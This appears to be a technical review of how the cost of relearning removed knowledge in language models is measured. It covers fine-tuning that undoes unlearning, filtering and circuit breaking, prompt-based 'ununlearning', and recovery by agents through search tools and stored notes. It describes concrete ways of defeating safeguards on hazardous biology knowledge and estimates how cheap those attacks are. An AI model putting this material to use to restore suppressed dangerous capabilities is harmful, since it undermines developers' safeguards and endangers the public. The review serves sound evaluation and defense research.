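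By the same approximation, training a billion-parameter model on the 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER would cost about 4 cents. Compute is hardly an obstacle at any of these prices, and a safeguard that multiplies the cost by 20 is still cheap to undo if the original cost was a fraction of a cent.

These prices leave out the training data and the skill to use it. The researchers consider this reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. It probably isn't reasonable for a language model and a truly dangerous subject. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that good fine-tuning text could cost tens of thousands of dollars to collect, the text could cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

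## Why published relearning costs differ so widely

O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model caught up with its unfiltered baseline after 0.10 million tokens of medical papers. The first number is about 3,000 times the second. The gap in training steps is even larger, 10,000 against two or three, because Glarou and Jaggi used larger steps of 40,960 tokens each.

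The first number is a run length fixed in advance, while the second is the point at which a model reached parity. Researchers already confuse the two kinds of measurement. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* presents O'Brien and colleagues' run as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance ("up to" 305 million tokens), but O'Brien and colleagues present it as evidence of resistance. Something else must differ too, because their models were still resisting relearning long after 0.10 million tokens.

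### Which differences could explain the gap

O'Brien and colleagues scored their models on exam questions, and Glarou and Jaggi scored theirs on how well they predicted the text of medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also checked how their smaller models did on medical questions at the moment they reached parity on papers. For the models trained with document filtering, the results were:

| Parameters | Tokens to parity on papers | Excess loss on medical questions before fine-tuning | Excess loss on medical questions at parity |
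|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.37 | 1.54 |

The excess is relative to the unfiltered baseline. None of these models got better at the questions, so parity on papers took very few tokens because it restored very little. These figures may understate medical learning, since fine-tuning on papers also made the 521-million-parameter model worse at general and biology questions, perhaps by pulling it away from the question format. Either way, the token count for parity on papers does not measure how much training it takes to relearn the ability that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

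Recovering a model's loss can take more compute than recovering a capability. The filtered protein models regained their ability to predict the effects of mutations well before their loss on viral sequences reached parity. At 650 million parameters, recovering the ability took 0.6 to 1.2 exaFLOPs, while bringing the loss to parity took 4.1 to 4.6.

Glarou and Jaggi kept the fastest learning rate they found, while O'Brien and colleagues averaged over four runs. The learning rate can matter a lot. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, a higher one cut the number of steps to about a twentieth.

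Model size explains less of the variation. O'Brien and colleagues' models are about seven times larger than Glarou and Jaggi's largest, but within Glarou and Jaggi's series, the tokens needed to undo document filtering fell from 0.13 million to 0.10 million as the models grew, a difference of less than one training step. The protein models needed more tokens as they grew, but at most four times as many at 650 million parameters as at 150 million.

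The breadth of the subject might also matter, since "medicine" is much broader than the biology in WMDP. The protein study measured recovery separately for several groups of viruses in the same 650-million-parameter model. Proteins from viruses that infect humans were back at parity by the first test, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, while proteins from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses took 4.1 to 4.6. The choice of test proteins changed the measured relearning cost at least sevenfold. But the narrower group recovered sooner, so this effect is in the wrong direction to explain why the narrower subject appeared to have a much higher relearning cost in language models.

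Roughly, a factor of 20 for the learning rate and 4 for size together explain a factor of 80, which leaves a factor of nearly 40 unexplained. The unexplained factor is probably larger, because 20 and 4 are the largest effects found in quite different experiments. Most of what remains likely comes from the choice of measure and from treating the length of a run as a threshold.

### How far the settings move a result

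Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, changed one fine-tuning setting at a time. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on the TOFU questions about invented authors, then made it forget a tenth of the authors with each of three methods: RMU, NPO (negative preference optimization, which trains a model to disfavor the forgotten answers), and their own pruning method, which sets selected weights to zero. They also had a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors.

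Their measure is extraction strength. It finds the shortest opening of an answer from which the model can complete the rest word for word, and subtracts the length of that opening, as a share of the answer, from 1. A score of 0.75 means that the model needs only the first quarter. After one pass through the forget and retain sets together, the scores were:

| Learning rate | Reference model | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
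|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

RMU looks like the most durable of the three methods at the lowest rate, but it is by far the least durable at twice that rate. The methods look alike at the highest rate only because fine-tuning damaged every model, including the reference model, whose general ability score fell from 0.593 to 0.446.

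Changing the optimizer had even larger effects. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) recovered nothing from any model, and Adafactor ruined them all. Adagrad brought the RMU model to 0.597 and left the pruned one at 0.137. Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate, but they ran all the optimizers at the same rate of 0.0001. AdamW, the usual choice, rescales the step for each weight and plain SGD doesn't, so a rate that is destructive for AdamW can be far too small for SGD. SGD's failure was probably due more to the learning rate than to SGD itself.

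Glarou and Jaggi found a milder effect when they carefully tuned each optimizer. They trained their main models with Muon, a newer optimizer, and fine-tuning those models with AdamW was slower. They also pretrained and fine-tuned some models with AdamW. For these models, undoing document filtering at 113 million parameters took 0.27 million tokens, compared with 0.13 million for the Muon version.

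The choice of relearning text also matters. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training on the forget set alone, or on paraphrases of it, restored little knowledge, while training on the forget and retain sets together restored a lot. But one pass through the combined set also takes many more training steps, which could account for some of the difference. Yoon and colleagues had found the same flaw in BLUR.

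Researchers often report a single setting anyway. *BLADE* (2026) introduces another unlearning method and tests it on TOFU with one pass of relearning on the forget set at a learning rate of 0.00002. That is twice Chen and colleagues' usual rate, and in their table the same doubling raises NPO's score from 0.137 to 0.259. The two papers also use different scores, so readers can't compare their results directly, even though both use one pass of relearning on the same benchmark.

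Concern about weak tests predates these papers. According to Glarou and Jaggi, Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that stronger fine-tuning can substantially reduce the durability reported in earlier work. O'Brien and colleagues cite Qi's team and another team for the finding that TAR struggled to withstand fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency. Partly for that reason, O'Brien's team did not use TAR as a comparison.

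### What a fixed budget can rank

Searching for the strongest fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, especially with a dozen methods to compare. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) use one small, fixed relearning budget for every method and claim only to rank the methods. This is a sensible way to compare methods with little compute, as long as readers don't treat the ranking as a measure of how safe each method is.

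Chen and colleagues' longer runs show how far the ordering can hold while the absolute result changes. They fine-tuned the same models for up to ten passes at a learning rate of 0.00001:

| Passes | Reference model | RMU | NPO | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

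Pruning ranks first at every training length, so a budget of one pass would have given the same ranking as longer training. But after one pass the pruned model appeared to have barely recovered, and nine more passes restored most of the material. Part of its final score of 0.752 is probably new learning, since the reference model, which had never learned the answers, reached 0.365 after the same training. The ranking is less stable when the learning rate changes, and RMU ranks first at the lowest rate. A fixed budget ranks methods reliably only if it is strong enough to restore some of the removed material.

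Chen and colleagues therefore discard any setting in which no model's score rises by at least 0.10. This rule is useful because a setting in which no model recovers, not even those that recover easily elsewhere, gives no information about any of them.

Ranking models only by how much fine-tuning changes their scores can also mislead. Chen and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model until its weights had moved nearly as far as pruning had moved them. Fine-tuning lowered the noisy model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions by 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 for the pruned model, so the noisy model seemed more robust. But the noise had hardly lowered accuracy (56.2 percent, compared with 58.3 for the original), so there was little to recover.

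The main part of TRIAGE guards against a similar mistake. Before looking at relearning, Ataee and Triantafillou measure how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's weights to three kinds of text: the forget text, related text the model should keep, and general text. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the methods changed the sensitivity to the forget text by less than 0.1 percent, which Ataee and Triantafillou call a "no-op". A relearning test on one of these models might show very little change because the model never forgot much.

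Chen and colleagues also try to rank methods without any fine-tuning. Their score depends on which weights unlearning changed, where Siddiqui and colleagues had looked at how far the weights moved overall. For the weight from input channel $j$ to output $i$, they define its importance for the forget set as

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r} + \epsilon}$$

where $x_j^{f}$ and $x_j^{r}$ measure how active the channel is on forget and retain text, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Swapping the two activities gives the importance for the retain set, $R_{ij}$. With $D$ for the squared weight changes, the score is

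$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

The forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG) is high when unlearning changed the weights that mostly serve the forgotten material. The gradient for a weight contains the activity of its input channel as a factor. If a channel is inactive on retain text, fine-tuning on that text can't move its weights, so the change survives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weaker against someone who has the forget text, because that text reactivates the channel.

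They tested the score on 30 treated versions of two small models, fine-tuning on forget and retain text together. Its rank correlation with recovery was −0.78, against −0.36 for distance (more negative is better). Without their own pruning method, which they had built on the same principle, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score takes 25 seconds to compute on the smaller model, compared with about half an hour for their shortest relearning run. It mostly separates pruning from ordinary unlearning methods and barely ranks the ordinary methods against each other. It also isn't measured in units of cost, so it can't be used to tell whether restoring the best-ranked model would cost ten dollars or ten thousand. The pruning also lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's general-knowledge score from 78.8 to 66.8 percent.

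### False recovery and false ignorance

A model's score can rise without the model regaining the removed knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent on the original WMDP biology questions, about 4 points below the score at which O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their baseline. A study that used these questions and a weak baseline could therefore report nearly full recovery for a model that had learned only to choose the longest answer.

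Multiple-choice accuracy can mislead even without such a shortcut. In a small experiment posted on a web forum, a researcher partly restored two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by removing one direction from their activations, then read what the models wrote for questions whose answers had changed. Only 40 percent of one model's newly correct answers, and 47 percent of the other's, came with reasoning that supported them. The rest came with unrelated text or reasoning that contradicted the chosen option. These failures do not necessarily all indicate false recovery, because unlearning had already damaged the models' ability to explain their answers. Even for questions they had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63 percent of the explanations passed the same check. The samples were also small.

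A model's loss on text may also fall because it has learned the style more than the facts. The medical models, for example, matched the baseline on papers but got no better at answering questions.

With a damaged model, it is easy to make the opposite error and conclude that knowledge is gone when it isn't. The forum experiment also fine-tuned six unlearned models on school mathematics problems. One of them went from 26 to 54 percent on the biology questions, but its general knowledge score also rose, from 25 to 55 percent. Unlearning had damaged this model so badly that it was failing at everything, so its low biology score was never evidence about its knowledge of biology. The RMU model rose from 28 to 70 percent on biology while its general knowledge score fell slightly, which is much better evidence that the biology knowledge had been there all along.

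A small model's multiple-choice accuracy may stay near chance even as it assigns more probability to the right answers, so low accuracy in a model of a few hundred million parameters is weak evidence that it hasn't started to learn the subject. Glarou and Jaggi therefore measure the loss on the text of the correct answer without showing the model any options, which also prevents it from scoring well by picking the longest one.

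### Does recovery get cheaper as models grow?

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered language models need a smaller share of their pretraining to catch up, while the protein researchers found the opposite. Developers would like to know which is right, because nearly all the experiments use models far smaller than the ones they release.

The two teams divided by different quantities. The protein models all had the same pretraining budget, whereas Glarou and Jaggi, who modeled their series on Rathi and Radford's, scaled the budget with model size. The shares below follow from their token counts and from the protein team's formula for operations:

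| Filtered models | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens to parity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 113 million | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% |
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Protein | 150 million | 315 billion | 260–390 million | 0.08–0.12% |
| Protein | 3 billion | 315 billion | 790–1,310 million | 0.25–0.42% |

From the smaller to the larger medical model, the number of tokens needed for relearning fell only by a factor of 1.3, but its share of pretraining tokens fell about twelvefold. The remaining factor of nine comes from the larger model's longer pretraining. If the protein team had pretrained its models in proportion to their size, the 3-billion-parameter model would have trained on 20 times as many tokens as the 150-million-parameter one. If each model had still needed the same number of tokens to recover as it actually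 did, the share would have fallen by a factor of 4 to 10. The opposite trends in the shares could therefore come from the amounts of pretraining alone.

The recovery costs would probably change, however. In the protein models with 650 million parameters, the damage from filtering grew at every checkpoint through the end of training. A larger model that trains for longer might fall further behind its baseline and need more text to catch up. Separating the effect of size from the effect of training length requires varying each on its own, but the protein team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

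The results also differ, though less, in the absolute number of tokens needed for relearning, which stayed about flat as the medical models grew but rose with size in the protein models. The protein team had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. They found that larger models learned faster per step but started further behind, and the larger gap outweighed the faster learning. In the medical models, the starting gap hardly changed between the two largest sizes. Document filtering raised the loss on medical papers by 0.23 at 521 million parameters and by 0.21 at 1.03 billion, so no growing gap offset the faster learning. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it rests on very few models. Neither trend can safely be extrapolated when deciding whether to release a much larger model.

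### What a report must state

Two relearning costs are comparable only if a reader can tell what each one bought and how hard the researchers looked for a cheaper way. That requires more than a token count:

- The scores before and after fine-tuning, for the treated model and for the unfiltered baseline after the same fine-tuning.
- Results on more than one measure, including questions without shortcuts and some text that the model generates itself.
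- The fine-tuning text, its size, how closely it matches the test, and what it cost to collect.
- The range of optimizers and learning rates that the researchers tried, and whether the best one lay inside that range. Glarou and Jaggi report that the next lower and next higher rates were slower or never reached parity, which is the kind of detail a reader needs.
- A model that is known to recover easily, tested with the same settings. If it doesn't recover, the test is too weak.
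- Tokens, steps and compute for the fine-tuning, the number of tokens in pretraining, the interval between tests, and the number of runs.
- Whether the run stopped because the model reached the target or because the budget ran out.

A fair comparison of the two figures that differ by a factor of 3,000 would mean fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, with the fastest settings anyone can find, until its score on the shortcut-free questions matches that of a baseline trained on the same papers. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could do this without repeating the pretraining.

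## Regaining knowledge by reading, searching and remembering

All the relearning measures so far are based on how much training it takes to change a model's weights. A model can also regain knowledge by reading, which requires no training, so even someone who can only send prompts can restore knowledge this way.

### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

Language models can learn a new task or concept from a description in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. "Ununlearning" means using this ability to reintroduce knowledge that a model has lost or never had. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that it defeats even perfect unlearning.

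Their example is a model that knows six basic features (ears, eyes, a tail, large size, stripes and galloping) and three animals defined by them. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If the developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can then restore the concept in one sentence by telling the model that a tiger is a big, striped cat.

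A better unlearning method would not help, because even a reference model that never trained on tigers understands the sentence just as well. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect such filters to have limits, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Teaching the model that a subject is off limits requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and a refusal can show a malicious user which requests were on the right track.

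The paper has no experiments, and its argument shows that recovery is possible but not how much effort it takes. Restoring the tiger takes one sentence because a tiger is a combination of things the model already knows. The dates in Deeb and Roger's experiments can't be restored this way, because the year of an event can't be worked out from other facts. The prompt has to contain the year, so whoever writes the prompt must already have it. A technical field probably lies between these cases, since some of its ideas follow from general science but many specific results are scattered across papers. The effort then depends on how much text the model needs and who has to find it.

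O'Brien and colleagues tested the reading step on the models they had trained on filtered data. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions based on 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers they also used for fine-tuning. Each question had to have one answer that experts would know, and had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

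The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped this, and the models failed questions even though the answers were in the prompt. This makes sense because circuit breaking acts whenever the model processes text on the subject, whether from a user or a search tool, while filtering only affects what the model learns in training.

No defense held when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. Their other results suggest why, since fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, and filtering had not stopped the models from using text they were given. Combining circuit breaking with filtering therefore adds little work for someone with the weights, who has to do a short fine-tuning run and find the right text.

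The questions are trivial for anyone who has the abstract, so the open-book test measures reading comprehension. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could use a paper in a longer piece of work, for which it may lack the background.

A model's ability to read can also help a developer who keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could offer one filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. This would serve the same purpose as GRAM's removable modules without changing how the model trains.

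### Agents that look the answer up

In the open-book test, the researchers supply the right passage, whereas an agent has to decide to search and then find the passage itself. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the team that tested pruning) measured how often unlearned models recover answers this way, which they call tool-mediated recovery.

Their main experiments used Qwen-3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and two benchmarks. MUSE Books asks about the Harry Potter novels, and RWKU asks about famous people, of whom they used 100. They unlearned this material with NPO and then gave the model tools. A higher score means that more of the forgotten knowledge reached the final answer:

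| Model | MUSE Books | RWKU |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 37.9 | 57.7 |
| Original, with tools | 43.3 | 74.6 |
| Unlearned, no tools | 9.7 | 44.6 |
| Unlearned, with tools | 29.8 | 68.6 |
| Unlearned, second training stage, with tools | 15.8 | 47.5 |

On RWKU, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. When both models used the same tools, which is the fair comparison, the unlearned model reached 92 percent of the original's score on RWKU and 69 percent on MUSE. Unlearning lowered the closed-book score much more on MUSE than on RWKU, possibly because Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on the MUSE books shortly before. Deeb and Roger found that recently taught facts are easier to remove.

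Running a model as an agent changes its prompts as well as its access to information, so Chen and colleagues also ran the agent with every tool switched off. The unlearned model then scored 45.8 on RWKU, so 22.8 of the 24 points it gained as an agent came from the tools.

The agent could find the text easily because, besides web search and Wikipedia, it had a local database of passages from the Harry Potter books and another of summaries about public figures. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the agent can find the answer with about one query.

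Some of the recovered knowledge may have come from the weights. In one example, the unlearned model was asked where Stephen King was born. Without tools, it named the wrong author and the wrong city. With tools, it replied that its search had found nothing specific about the birthplace, then correctly gave Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". The search seems to have brought back a suppressed fact without supplying it, though one example can't show how often this happens.

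The second training stage is meant to stop the agent from looking up forgotten material. The agent answers questions with its tools, and another model scores everything the agent did. On forget questions, a safe refusal earns 1 point, searching for the target without exposing it loses 0.5, and giving the answer away loses 2. On other questions, a correct answer earns 1 point and an unnecessary refusal loses 1, so that the agent doesn't learn to refuse everything. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

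The second stage removed 88 percent of the gain from tools on RWKU and 70 percent on MUSE. It removed less than half of the gain for Qwen-2.5-7B on MUSE, where tools had raised the score from 10.0 to 32.9 and the second stage lowered it only to 22.4. The training took about two hours on a server with four consumer graphics cards. On RWKU, the score for related knowledge, which the model should keep, fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

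The trained agent still called a tool on 63.6 percent of the RWKU forget questions, down from 76.6 percent before training, so part of the improvement must come from the agent withholding what it found. This is a weak defense against the adversary Chen and colleagues describe, who sets up the agent and chooses its prompts and tools, because that person can read the search results. Prompts also weakened the effect of the training. An instruction to search before answering raised the score from 47.5 to 59.6, though the model without the second stage rose further, from 68.6 to 89.9. None of their robustness tests included fine-tuning the treated model, which would probably undo the training about as easily as it undoes other post-training safeguards. The second stage is more useful to a company that wants its own assistant not to reproduce a copyrighted book.

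### Agents that keep notes

Many agents store notes between sessions, so knowledge removed from a model's weights may remain in the notes. In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in medical question answering, where a patient may ask for their data to be deleted. If the developer removes a patient's diagnosis from the weights but leaves it in the notes, the agent learns it again by reading them. If the developer deletes only the note, the model may produce the diagnosis from its weights and write it down again. Wang and colleagues call this loop backflow.

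Deleting one note isn't enough, because the agent may have written summaries based on it. One method records which notes each summary came from. It first blocks and deletes the original notes and whatever depends only on them, then trains the weights to be uncertain about the deleted material. This order keeps the training from teaching the model the same information again.

An agent with memory can save a fact once it has found it and get it back with a single lookup, so even if the first recovery takes a lot of work, every later one may take almost none.

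Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, put the weights, the notes and the tools into one benchmark, AUBench. They define how recoverable the forgotten knowledge is for an agent $A$ as

$$\text{Rec}_f(A) = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[S_f\big(\tau_A(x;c,\alpha)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question about the forgotten material, $c$ is a condition such as "with memory" or "with search", and $\alpha$ is a permitted strategy for prompting the agent and using its tools. $\tau_A$ is the record of everything the agent does, and $S_f$ measures how much of the forgotten knowledge appears in it. The supremum is the highest average score under any condition and strategy. Unlearning succeeds if this worst-case score stays below a chosen threshold and the agent loses no more than a set amount of its other abilities.

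The worst case is the right standard because an adversary will use whatever works best, which is also why relearning cost is a minimum over methods. The definition also counts an answer that appears in the search results even if the agent leaves it out of its final reply. But it ignores effort, so a strategy that needs one search counts the same as one that needs ten thousand, as long as both are permitted. The cost could be defined as the smallest limit on the number of searches at which recoverability crosses the threshold.

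AUBench builds on TOFU's 200 invented authors, ten of whom the models have to forget. Lin and colleagues used three unlearning methods: gradient difference (GD), NPO, and a method called KL, which raises the loss on forget text while holding the model's predictions on other text close to the original's. The score measures how many words the final reply shares with the reference answer, in percent. Each cell gives the score on the forgotten authors and then on the retained ones:

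| Model and method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both | Highest forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama, GD | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 | 47.9 |
| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 | 32.1 |
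| Qwen3-8B, original | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen, GD | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 | 36.9 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 | 27.5 |

The last column gives the worst case over the four tested conditions, so it can only understate the true recoverability. Taking the worst case changes the ranking on Qwen. KL forgot the most when the model answered from its weights alone, but it had the highest forget score once the agent had both memory and search. That agent searched on only 0.5 percent of the forget questions, so it was in effect using memory alone, yet it scored about 7 points higher than in the memory condition. The prompt format therefore seems to matter.

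What the scores mean depends on whether the stores held records of the forgotten authors, and Lin and colleagues give conflicting accounts of this. They write in the dataset description that the searchable collection has records for all 200 authors, but in a figure caption that neither the memory nor the profile store contained any record of the forgotten ones. The memory scores fit the caption better. Adding memory raised the average score by 21.9 points on retained authors but only 4.0 on forgotten authors, which would be odd if the memory store had covered both groups equally.

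If the notes didn't mention the forgotten authors, the small gain on them can't come from reading their records. Notes about other authors may have led the model to use wording closer to the reference answers, or they may have brought back suppressed knowledge, as in the Stephen King example. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory restored access to the forgotten knowledge, but we can't tell whether it did without knowing what the agent had available to read.

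The results with search are weak evidence about recovery in either case. Search lowered the average score from 29.7 to 12.9 on forgotten authors and from 34.9 to 17.3 on retained authors. Qwen often returned an empty answer, and in one example an agent asked about one author described another. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the low retain scores limit what they can conclude. Their results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, whose agents, when given tools, also improved on the MUSE questions they were supposed to answer.

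### What a search costs

These studies score answers but don't measure the effort needed to recover them. Chen et al. and Lin et al. report how often an agent used a tool at all, but not how many searches, pages or tokens it needed per recovered answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, show how to do this for ordinary web-search questions. They add up everything an agent uses on a question in money:

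$$C = c_{\text{token}} + \sum_i c_i P_i$$

where $c_{\text{token}}$ is the price of the tokens the model reads and writes, $c_i$ is the number of times it uses tool $i$, and $P_i$ is the price of one use. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, with different limits on the number of tool calls. The last column divides the cost per question by the share of correct answers:

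| Limit per tool | Searches per question | Pages opened | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| 30 | 13.77 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents | 76 cents |
| 100 | 14.24 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| 10, with a running count of calls left | 8.48 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

Raising the call limit tenfold hardly helped, because the agent usually stopped long before reaching it. Telling the agent how many calls it had left worked as well as the tenfold limit and cost less. A measured search cost therefore depends on how well the agent is set up, just as a fine-tuning cost depends on the learning rate.

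Searching costs less than a dollar per answer, but that cost recurs with every new question, while fine-tuning is paid for once. Someone with a few questions would search, but someone with thousands of questions on one subject might prefer to fine-tune if they had the weights and the text. Saved notes make searching less expensive when the questions overlap.

The number of searches is a poor measure of how hard something is to find. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of web-search questions about Korea, most models made more searches on the questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 calls did not consistently improve the results of the two models tested. Averaging only over successful attempts would therefore understate how much searching is needed to regain knowledge this way.

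A search can also fail because nobody has published the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that looks through records for a missing detail. The detail is there with probability $p$, and if it is, each search finds it with probability $\alpha$. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

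Each failed search makes it more likely that the detail isn't there. If $p$ and $\alpha$ are both one half, the first search succeeds 25 percent of the time. After one failure, the next search has a 17 percent chance of success, and after five, 1.5 percent. Finding a detail that is there takes $1/\alpha$ searches on average, but no number of searches will find one that isn't. An average number of searches per question combines these two cases, so a study should report both the share of questions that have a findable answer and the average number of searches needed to find those answers.

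The recovery experiments nearly all set $p$ close to 1. O'Brien and colleagues put the answer in the prompt, and Chen and colleagues chose famous people and best-selling novels as topics, then added databases about them. Dangerous knowledge is likely to be harder to find, especially details that experts avoid publishing. If a detail isn't public, an agent would have to work it out by trial and error.

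### Could a person run the same search?

O'Brien and colleagues question whether a model regaining knowledge through search is a concern at all. A person can use the same search tool, so the model probably gives them little extra help. This is convincing for single facts, such as where Stephen King was born, which a person can look up without an agent.

The argument that a model with search adds little to what a person could find alone is less convincing when the answer is spread over many documents. The person then has to know what to search for, read a great deal, decide which conflicting papers to trust and understand technical prose. An agent may do much of the reading and selection for them, and it may make up for skills they don't have. A filtered model might be worse at this work than an unfiltered one, since choosing between papers takes background knowledge, but the open-book test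 is too easy to show whether it is.

The objection also applies to filtering itself. If public information is no help to a person who could have found it themselves, then a model that recalls it from its weights is no help either, and removing public text from the training data protects very little. Anyone who thinks filtering is worthwhile must therefore believe that saving people effort matters, and needs to know how much of that effort a filtered model with a search tool still saves.

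Measuring this would require human participants as well as models. One group could work on a harmless but demanding task with search alone, another with search and a filtered model, and a third with search and an unfiltered model. Comparing the first two groups' time and success would show how much the filtered model still helps, and comparing the last two would show how much help filtering removed.

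## Counting the steps an agent needs to learn by acting

When an agent has to work out an unpublished detail, the relearning cost is the number of interaction steps it needs. Steps measure experience, which extra computing can't always replace. If the answer depends on how a particular material behaves, for example, the agent eventually has to test the material, however long it reasons first.

### Sample complexity

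In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards as they act, the number of steps an agent needs to learn is called sample complexity. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, studies how much data an agent must collect before it acts well. The answer depends on how the agent gets its data. The hardest case is an agent that has one unbroken chain of experience and can never go back to the start. Learning is much easier with a simulator, which lets the agent try any action in any situation.

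Kakade describes an environment as $S$ states, in each of which the agent chooses one of $A$ actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, possibly with some randomness. The agent plans $T$ steps ahead. For the unbroken chain, Kakade counts the steps at which the agent's expected reward over the rest of its plan, $V_t$, falls short of the best possible, $V^*_t$, by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. With $T$, $\varepsilon$ and the permitted chance of failure fixed, some algorithm achieves

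$$V_t \ge V^*_t - \varepsilon \quad \text{at all but } \tilde{O}(S^2A) \text{ steps}$$

The tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. $S^2A$ is the number of probabilities in a full description of the environment, since each of the $S \times A$ combinations of state and action can lead to any of $S$ states. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 40,000 such probabilities. The number of poor steps stays the same however long the agent runs.

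The algorithm plans optimistically, as if every state it doesn't yet know well gave the highest possible reward, so it keeps heading for unfamiliar states until it has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results. There are only $S \times A$ combinations of state and action to try, so exploration eventually ends. Kakade also proved a lower bound that grows only in proportion to $S$, and later algorithms came close to it. An agent can therefore act well before it has an accurate picture of its environment. If every action has a fixed result, the number of poor steps is at most $S \times A \times T$, and in the worst case no algorithm improves on this by more than a constant factor.

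### Why related knowledge saves steps

An agent is trying to open a lock with a six-digit code. A correct digit moves the lock on by one stage, a wrong digit sends it back to the start, and the agent can see which stage it has reached. Pressing digits at random takes about 1.1 million presses on average. An agent that remembers the result of each press needs at most 195, well within the bound of $6 \times 10 \times 6 = 360$. If it also knows that all six digits are the same, it needs at most 15. An agent that knows the code needs 6.

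The agent that needs 15 presses knows something about what the answer looks like, though not the answer itself. Kearns and Koller proved a more general result of this kind in 1999, which *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* summarizes. Exploration becomes feasible in an environment made of separate parts if the agent knows how the environment divides up, although computing a plan can still be very hard. Twenty switches have about a million joint settings, but if the agent knows that each switch responds only to its own lever, it has 20 small rules to learn.

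A filtered model is in a similar position, because its knowledge of neighboring sciences and general habits, such as changing one thing at a time, should shorten its search. A worst-case bound for an agent that starts with no knowledge is therefore a poor guide to how many steps such a model needs.

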